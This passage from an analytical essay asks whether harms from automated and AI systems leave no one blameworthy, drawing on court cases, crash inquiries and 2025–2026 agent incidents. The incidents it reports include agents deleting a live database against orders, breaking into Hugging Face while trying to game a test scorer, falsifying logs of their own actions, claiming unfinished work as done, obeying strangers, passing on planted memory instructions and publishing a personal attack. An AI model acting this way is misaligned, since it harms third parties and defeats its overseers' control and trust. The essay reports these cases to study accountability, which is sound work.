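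Morrison welcomed the finding. In a statement quoted in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, he said that "ministers must be able to rely on the accuracy of the advice" from their departments. This appeal to the knowledge condition has some force when officials have misled the people above them, but it only moves the blame to whoever gave the bad advice. If a minister had relied on a confident but mistaken prediction from a learning system, there would be no liar to blame, and several people might have tested the system properly. Robodebt doesn't show how a case like that would turn out.

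In both the Australian and Dutch cases, an agency treated people as cheats on thin evidence, the state paid, and years of investigation led to few or no known penalties for officials. Australia's system did not use machine learning, so the same outcome in the Netherlands is poor evidence that machine learning made it hard to hold anyone responsible.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The federal National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash almost tenth of a second by tenth of a second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

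| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
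| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, now fully in the car's path, and the software holds back from braking for one second |
| 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel |

The changing labels may well have come from learned software, since engineers usually train this kind of program on examples. But they mattered so much because of how people had designed the car to use them. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something standing still or travelling along the next lane. The design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

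By a rough calculation, the car needed about 40 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. It was about 110 metres from Herzberg when the radar first detected her, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected an emergency. The software then paused for a second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the pause, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to use emergency braking only when that could prevent a crash, not just soften one. Uber relied on the driver to brake in such cases, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

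Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

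The NTSB named the probable cause as the distraction of the driver, who had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, as well as Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the events "predictable except for the exact time and place". He thought the crash did not deserve to be called an accident. Matthias would say that the unpredictability of the exact time and place is what matters.

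Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after her death, and in 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system that the human had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it. Elish's main examples are the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

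The Tempe driver seems to fit this description only partly. She is the only person with a criminal conviction for Herzberg's death, but she had more control than the term implies. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Porter's Jacinta, who gets a warning too late to act on it, fits the description much better.

How much control the driver had depends on whether one counts only the last six seconds or the whole job. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and an employer that leaves one person alone to watch a machine that rarely fails can expect her attention to drift. This reduces her blame a little, but it hardly excuses watching television at the wheel, which she chose to do.

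Uber's managers also had a different kind of control, since they could have kept the second crew member or looked at the recordings. The most plausible verdict is that the driver was at fault but carried far too large a share of the blame.

A moral crumple zone is not a responsibility gap. If the operator takes the blame for failures by managers and designers, they are still responsible, and blaming her shields them. Blaming her would cover up a gap only if nobody else had done anything wrong. Sparrow feared that officers who launch autonomous weapons might be blamed in this way. In Tempe, much of the fault lay with others.

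### How a jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash

A year after the Tempe crash, another distracted driver relied on a partly automated car, and this time a jury considered the manufacturer's share of responsibility. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

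McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, according to CBT News. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that the car had no defect. In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. They ordered Tesla to pay Angulo $23.1 million in compensation and the estate of Benavides $19.5 million, and they added punitive damages of $200 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

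Tesla's share of the compensation is a third of the total losses, which matches its share of the fault. The punitive damages are separate from that division and are meant to punish, so they are the part of the verdict that comes closest to a finding that Tesla deserved blame and didn't merely owe money. They leave Tesla with by far the larger bill, despite its smaller share of the fault.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July, when the Chamber and other business groups asked the court to throw out the verdict. They argue that the verdict would require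 carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive award is excessive.

Their objection about safety features, like most of the dispute about Tesla's fault, concerns what a careful manufacturer should have done. Somebody remains responsible for this crash whether or not the appeal court accepts that objection. If it does, it will have decided that Tesla met its legal duties, but McGee will still be at fault for looking for his phone.

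Autopilot used learned software to recognise the road and other vehicles, but the plaintiffs didn't need to explain how that software reached its results. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. People at Tesla made these decisions well before the crash, and anyone could see them in the manual or the advertising, so a jury could assess them without understanding the software.

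In both the Tempe and Florida cases, the driver was looking away from the road and the company had made it easier to do so. The Tempe case was criminal, and a criminal court decides whether the defendant committed a crime, so the faults of others are mostly irrelevant. In the Florida civil case, jurors could assign each party a percentage of the fault. Whether the nearest human becomes a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the failures of others, therefore depends partly on which kind of court hears the case, as well as on statutes on driverless cars and product liability.

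### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there stated that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

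In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He took it to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot was just part of the company's website. He said it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

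The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to, and Air Canada never explained that argument. People often cite the case as one in which a company blamed its AI, which goes a little beyond the record. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. This was an easy conclusion to reach because the airline offered almost no evidence and didn't tell him what kind of chatbot it used. The exchange took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program was probably an older type, perhaps one that gave answers an employee had written in advance. If so, someone at Air Canada wrote down the wrong policy.

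The decision is therefore a weaker precedent for learning systems than its fame suggests. If the airline had used a language model, tested it on 10,000 questions about fares, corrected every error it found and still given Moffatt a wrong answer, a tribunal might well have ordered it to pay, but it would have been harder to say that anyone had been careless. Moffatt would then have received the same C$650.88 but had nobody to blame, which probably would not matter to someone who only wanted a refund.

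### Sorting the five cases

| Case | Did the software learn? | Consequences by 2026 | How the case sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Yes, but with irregular retraining | A government resigned, the ministry received a fine and victims receive compensation; ministers would not give a number of sanctioned officials | For the choice of indicators, someone responsible but not identified |
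| Robodebt | No | Refunds and settlements; corruption findings against two officials, without prosecution | Someone identified but not fully held to account |
| Uber in Tempe | Probably in part | Probation for the driver; Uber settled and faced no charges | Several at fault, with too much blame on the nearest person |
| Benavides v. Tesla | In part | The driver settled; Tesla is appealing against a $243 million verdict | Two parties identified and, so far, held to account |
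| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Unknown, probably not | The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 | A company identified and held to account |

Someone seems to have been responsible in each of these cases. The Dutch case comes closest to an exception because investigators may never learn who chose the indicators, but not knowing who chose them doesn't mean that nobody was responsible. None of the cases clearly shows the wrong person being blamed, although the Tempe driver took more than her share of the blame.

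A believer in present gaps could reply that the sorting relies on control over risk. Matthias's stricter standard requires control over what the machine actually does, and nobody at Uber could have foreseen that the software would classify this particular woman as a vehicle, then an unknown object and then a bicycle. Uber's engineers might therefore have an excuse on his standard. But even then there is no gap in Tempe, because the driver could have stopped the car. If the driver had been attentive and had a few seconds less to react, the crash would have been the sort of case Matthias had in mind, and it would again matter whether Uber was right to take the risk.

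The result also does little to decide between the future view and the no-gap view. Dutch officials checked each selected application, and both cars had someone at the wheel who was supposed to pay attention. If gaps require full autonomy, these cases would not contain any. The cases count mainly against the claim that gaps are already common wherever agencies and companies use learning systems, since even well-known examples of harm from automation involve ordinary carelessness, haste or deceit.

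### Why five inquiries find no gap

These five cases are a small, non-random sample. Suppose everyone had taken reasonable care in one of every ten serious harms involving a learning system. A random sample of five would have about a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of including no such harm, and it would take 29 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

Real inquiries are far from a random sample of harms, because parliaments, prosecutors and lawyers pursue cases in which they suspect wrongdoing. If 10 percent of all harms are blameless, and a harm involving fault is five times as likely to lead to an inquiry as a blameless one, then only about 2 percent of inquiries will concern blameless harms. The chance that five inquiries include none of them is then about 90 percent. These records would therefore probably show no gap even if gaps exist.

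The procedures also make it hard to record that nobody was to blame. Jurors who find fault have to divide all of it among the parties, and can't leave 20 percent to bad luck. Rivers had to decide only whether the customer's claim was more likely than not to be justified, and the customer had kept a screenshot while the airline brought hardly any evidence. The NTSB by law assigns no blame, and its findings on Uber are about what would have made the crash less likely. Nearly every crash has such causes, even when no one deserves blame. Uber told investigators after the crash that its newer software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. This shows that a better system was possible, but not that the engineers were at fault for lacking it in March 2018.

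People can also deserve blame that a court never assigns. Two Australian officials intentionally misled others but will not stand trial because of rules about evidence. Those rules have nothing to do with whether the officials deserve blame. Similarly, a company that settles early may never have to explain publicly what its employees knew.

Blameless harms are more likely to turn up in routine records than in famous inquiries. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and the NTSB report covers them in one paragraph. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. People usually blame the driver behind, and usually rightly, but a car that brakes where no human would, for reasons its engineers can't reconstruct, could cause a collision that neither driver had reason to expect.

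## Incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Someone sat at the wheel in the Tempe and Florida crashes, and Dutch officials checked each application that the risk model selected. Many AI agents work without anyone in such a role. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a live system or the open internet before a person reviews them. This seems to be the situation that defenders of the future view expected from later machines, so incidents with agents should be a good place to look for a responsibility gap.

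### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and posting about his progress on X. After about a week, he wrote that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without his permission. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

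When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology that mentioned panic and a catastrophic error of judgement. News reports quoted this apology as a confession. It is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model tends to write what suits the conversation, such as an apology after an accusation.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This is common practice in programming, so Replit could have done it before selling the agent. An agent with permission to delete live data might obviously do so at some point, even though nobody could have predicted that it would delete this database on that day. A company that gave a new trainee the same permission would also get much of the blame if the trainee deleted the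 data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had carried it out while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards used in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

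METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account of what the agents did, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. They were wrong about the scoring, since OpenAI's version lacked the check they were concerned about, and the attack did not improve their results.

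The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them judged the attack to be outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "arguably unauthorized". Another agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes. If people had exchanged these messages, investigators would have started with whoever gave the order, but here they had to look for people further back in the chain of events.

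METR's investigation can't help much with that search. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
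|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face without OpenAI detecting it |
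| July 19 to 21 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it informs Hugging Face and then the public |

For about eight days, agents acted in an open setting and nobody at OpenAI foresaw or corrected what they did. Whether this was full autonomy depends on what "able" means. OpenAI's staff were able to stop the test runs, and began to do so on July 19, but they couldn't stop an attack they didn't know about. Porter's Jacinta was similarly able to take the wheel in a literal sense but not in a practical one.

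On the more generous reading, full autonomy had arrived by July 2026, if only by accident and for a week. People who think responsibility gaps belong to the future could accept this and keep their view. They hold that a gap requires full autonomy, but they don't claim that every harm from a fully autonomous machine creates one. They would only have to drop the argument that gaps can't exist yet because no machine is fully autonomous.

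### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta's office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them with too little oversight in a "flawed and exploitable" setting. The office also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and obstructed the state's investigation. The complaint accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights a community shares.

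According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists some of the other incidents in the complaint, including cases at the Wikimedia Foundation and on Australian government websites. The total is weak evidence of how much harm the agents did, because it could include anything from a stray request to a break-in. It is more relevant to what OpenAI knew, but the dates would be more useful for that, because only incidents before July 2026 could have warned anyone about Hugging Face.

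The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make the company give up any profits from its alleged misconduct. It is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC but no employees, so even a complete victory might not establish which person was at fault.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and he pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. He did not suggest that the agents were responsible instead of the company, a defence that some laws now rule out.

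This reply may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it is a weak answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could have prepared for a challenge that every lab has identified, unless the labs identified it only after the attack. OpenAI itself traces the tendency to cheat on tests to a program that, at least a decade ago, learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points instead of finishing the race.

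| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | METR found this in the agents' messages and transcripts |
| Staff saw warning signs in May and June, and the tests continued | OpenAI admits this |
| The agents accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face said so, according to Xinhua |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Alleged; the state says that OpenAI told its investigators so |
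| OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the investigation | Alleged |
| The attack was foreseeable | Alleged; the facts that OpenAI admits support it, but no court has ruled |

The accounts conflict on how OpenAI discovered the attack, which bears on how well it was monitoring the agents. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI writes that its own alert on July 19 led it to the agents, and that it told Hugging Face the next day. On either account, the agents had finished breaking in almost a week before OpenAI found out.

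### Why the dispute turns on foreseeability

In its complaint, California calls the attack foreseeable but also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both can be true, because someone who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a park can predict that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Matthias treated unpredictable behaviour as an excuse for the people who make and use a machine, whereas California treats OpenAI's knowledge of that unpredictability as part of the accusation.

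If people at OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of attack, they met the knowledge condition. They also had control over the risk, since they could have kept the tests shut down or watched the agents more closely. Somebody would then be to blame, and there would be no responsibility gap. If nobody could have foreseen it, even people who took every reasonable precaution would have failed to prevent it. Hugging Face would still have a strong claim that someone ought to answer for the attack, but there might be nobody it could fairly blame, which would be a responsibility gap or something very close to one.

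As with the forged invoice, responsibility depends on whether people could have foreseen enough to take a precaution. By July 7, when the tests resumed, OpenAI's responders had learned that agents in the same kind of test had taken control of one of the company's own services. Even without guessing that Hugging Face would be the target, they could have seen that the agents might get out again. A suitable precaution was also available, since according to OpenAI's report, the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Königs asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to name some conduct that a machine's autonomy excuses, and restarting a test after two alarms seems unlikely to qualify.

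The answer might be different if the attack had come earlier. On May 13 an agent had already searched Hugging Face's site for a file it needed for a training task. OpenAI knew then that models cheat, but the message board was a day old, the internal team had not yet seen it in use, and few people would have expected separate agents to start pooling their work. If the agent had done serious damage that day, OpenAI could have said with some justice that it had prepared for the dangers it knew about, but no lab could say so after the reports of August 2026.

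Even for July, it is hard to say which person was at fault. One team had seen the message board in May. The on-call staff who let the run continue in June had traced the alert to a test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't understand what the message board meant, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The fault may lie mostly with whoever should have made sure that such observations reached the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles these incidents. Until it publishes more, or a court makes it do so, outsiders can conclude that someone was probably responsible, but they can't identify that person.

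### A wrong setting and a reckless model

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

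OpenAI's agents got past barriers that people had put up. In Anthropic's tests, the barrier was missing because of a human mistake, which makes it easier to identify a responsible person. But Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

A human security tester whom Anthropic had hired and told that the network was a copy would share the blame with whoever set up the test if she found signs that it was real and carried on anyway. A model can behave the same way, but it isn't a fair target of blame. So the share she would have borne either passes to the company or disappears.

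This is not a gap on Himmelreich's definition, since someone is responsible for the break-ins. It might be one on the definition by Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, because the people responsible may be less accountable than the harm seems to call for. An engineer who chose a wrong setting in a hurry made an ordinary mistake, and it would be harsh to blame her as if she had decided to attack a stranger's computer.

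Still, there is good reason to think that most of the tester's share of the responsibility passes to the company. Anthropic trained the model whose recklessness it describes, whereas an employer hires people whose characters were formed elsewhere. If Anthropic had reason to expect such behaviour, it should have checked the test environment all the more carefully. The share would disappear only if the training was careful and the recklessness came as a surprise, leaving a large harm and a small slip. That combination existed long before AI, as when people drowned because a crewman had left a ferry's doors open.

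### Agents with too many people to obey

Companies with large technical staffs ran the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle ordinary messages from several people at once. They set up agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a memory that persists between conversations. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

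The researchers' successful attempts are documented in eleven case studies, and the agents resisted several other attempts. Agents obeyed strangers, got stuck in loops that wasted computing power, and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent gave 124 email records to a researcher who was not its owner. It apologised when the same researcher accused it of violating privacy, which is another reason not to treat an agent's apology as establishing who was at fault.

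A study like this can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is. The agents were also far from fully autonomous. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work alone. Shapira and colleagues place them at level two on a scale from zero (no autonomy) to five. If the study did reveal responsibility gaps, it would support the view that such gaps already exist, even without fully autonomous agents.

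The paper concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". In its main example, a researcher called Natalie emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email and eventually offered to reset its whole email account. Natalie agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked a second time. The reset wiped Ash's local email setup, which its owner, Chris, had to reinstall by hand, but the message with the secret remained in the mailbox.

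Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. But much of the answer seems clear from the record they publish. Natalie asked for the reset and confirmed it twice, knowing that the account wasn't hers. She doesn't deserve reproach, because she was taking part in an experiment that invited such behaviour. Outside a laboratory, though, someone who did this to a stranger's account would be the first person to blame. The owner and the developers might share some of the blame for letting an agent take drastic steps at anyone's request.

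The study's wording leaves open the possibility that someone is responsible. Several people may share responsibility for an outcome for which "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility." Responsibility that isn't clearly attributable may be hard to trace or divide, and if it isn't enforceable, nobody can make the responsible person answer for the outcome.

The study comes closer to showing a responsibility gap in cases where agents influence each other. In one case, an outsider planted instructions in an agent's memory, and the agent shared a link to them with a second agent unprompted. The second agent's owner might have had no dealings with the outsider and no reason to distrust the first agent. The owner would then have a good excuse, but there would be no gap, because the outsider has none. A gap would require the bad instructions to start with an agent, as some of the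 messages before the Hugging Face attack did, rather than with a malicious person.

### An agent with no known owner

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh by name in a post on its blog. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He had rejected the agent's proposed change to the program's code because the project wanted a person to stand behind each contribution. The post blamed his decision on prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

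Shambaugh didn't know whom to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which works on an ordinary personal computer, and no company keeps a list of who uses it. Someone claiming to be the agent's operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared. But the operator had given the agent instructions that encouraged strong opinions and discouraged backing down.

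As long as the operator stays anonymous, outsiders can't check any of this or rule out that a person wrote the post and used the agent as a disguise. If so, that person wronged Shambaugh deliberately. If the operator's account is true, he or she was at least careless in letting a combative agent interact with strangers and paying little attention to what it published. Someone is responsible in either case, but Shambaugh can't identify that person, who could do it again.

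### What action records could settle

With a record of who ran MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact on the first day. Shapira and colleagues review several proposals of this kind. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, suggests agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Shavit and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier that can be traced to a person. Chan and colleagues propose shared technical standards that would link each action to an agent or a person and help people report and undo harmful actions.

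Identifiers would be least effective against the operators who most need tracing. People can run open-source software without registering it, and someone planning an attack would be unlikely to give a real name. Number plates have the same problem, but they work fairly well because police can stop a car that has none. Similarly, a website could turn away agents that don't identify a verified owner, if it could tell agents from people.

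The Hugging Face incident shows that important questions can remain open even when there are plenty of records. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. A log is therefore much more useful if operators store it where the agent can't write to it. The main question left about OpenAI is what its managers knew in June and July, and investigators can't learn that from an agent's log. The Dutch inquiry needed minutes and emails as well as the model's missing files, and an inquiry into OpenAI would also need minutes and emails.

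In Ash's case, by contrast, the record was nearly complete. Everyone knew who owned the agent, who had asked for the reset and what happened next, but the researchers still declined to say who was at fault. They lacked an agreed standard for what an owner, a developer or a stranger owes to the others. Better logs can't establish that standard, though customs and court decisions might, as they have for people who lend out cars or keep dogs.

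So identity and action records would close some of the apparent gaps. In those cases someone was responsible all along, and the difficulty was in tracing them. Records can also prevent a real gap by changing what people should have known. A company that holds logs of its agents leaving each other unauthorised messages can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble, and if nobody read the logs, the company can be asked to explain why.

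Even good records may show that nobody was at fault. Suppose an agent causes serious harm, its log is complete and unaltered, and emails show that its developers and owner took every precaution anyone could reasonably have asked of them. If the harm was more than an accident, that record would be the best available evidence for a responsibility gap. People who think that gaps already exist therefore have as much reason to want good records as people who deny it.

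## What laws and liability rules show about the gap

A court can order a company to pay for a harm even when nobody was at fault. Lawmakers have recently written several rules about who is legally responsible for AI systems and driverless cars. A new rule may show that lawmakers found a hole in existing law. It may also show that they can close it without changing the machines, as one would expect if Johnson is right that responsibility is a matter of choice. But lawmakers often act on problems they only fear, so a new rule doesn't prove that any victim had gone without a remedy.

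### Three ways to make somebody pay

Suppose a cleaning robot in a supermarket runs into a customer, Elena, and breaks her wrist. She loses €8,000 in wages and medical costs.

Under fault liability, Elena must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. She will probably win if the manager ignored two reports of near misses, but she will probably lose if the robot had worked for a year without trouble and the staff had followed the manual.

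Under strict liability, Elena can claim compensation from the manufacturer if she shows that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer can't defend itself by proving that its engineers were careful. But Elena can still lose, because a robot can hurt someone without being defective.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If an employee switched off the robot's sensors to finish sooner, Elena can claim from the supermarket, even if its managers did nothing wrong. But if the robot hit her and no employee had done anything wrong, she has no such claim, because vicarious liability requires a wrongful act by a person. Courts don't regard software as capable of committing a wrong, though a parliament could pass a law that treats the robot as an employee.

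Rens and Haller (2025), in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, point out that liability usually depends on human intent, foreseeable harm or clear causation, and that AI agents make all three harder to establish. They would make service providers liable because these companies are often in the best position to pay compensation. A company's ability to pay is a sensible reason to make it liable, but it doesn't show that the company is to blame for the harm.

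### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the most ambitious new rules and replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, so no court has yet decided a claim under it. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and several will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that three had finished by late summer and twelve had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Bulgaria's government had not sent its draft to parliament by November 27, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). A directive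 normally doesn't bind private companies until it is part of national law, so victims in the slower countries may have to rely on the old rules until then.

Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, add that the developer of an AI system counts as the system's manufacturer. Both points come from the text sent to the lawmakers for signature.

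Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour is still liable if that behaviour hurts someone. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for behaviour they couldn't predict, but European lawmakers decided that manufacturers should pay for the harm it causes.

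The directive also deals with Matthias's point that a machine's behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after the sale. The manufacturer of an ordinary product can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. It can't do so if the defect comes from software it still controls, and it keeps control as long as it can send updates. Suppose Elena's robot left the factory in good order but learned in the supermarket to take corners too fast. The manufacturer would still be liable if the robot had become less safe than shoppers are entitled to expect.

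Under the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect of its product. Sparrow, by contrast, thought that a warning to buyers might excuse a weapon's programmer. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability because a user's attention wandered, if such a lapse was foreseeable.

### When proof is too difficult

Elena may not know why the robot hit her, and she has no access to its software. Some courts have made it very hard for claimants to prove their case. Bird & Bird's *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof* cites a 2021 judgment in which a Barcelona appeal court required conclusive proof that the defect had caused the harm and refused to rely on probabilities.

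The new directive helps her in stages:

1. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
3. If it complies but proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the product is technically complex, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The court then presumes the point she couldn't prove.
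4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the robot was defective. Elena would lose in a court that demands near certainty, but under the directive she could win if "likely" means more likely than not and the court accepts that full proof was too difficult. The recitals list machine learning as one source of this difficulty, and she wouldn't have to explain how the robot's software works.

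These rules are good evidence that victims already have trouble proving their claims. According to the recitals, this trouble emerged in applying the 1985 directive and is connected with the growing complexity of products in general. But a claimant may be unable to prove a defect because a careless company guards its files, so lawmakers can make proof easier without believing that nobody was to blame.

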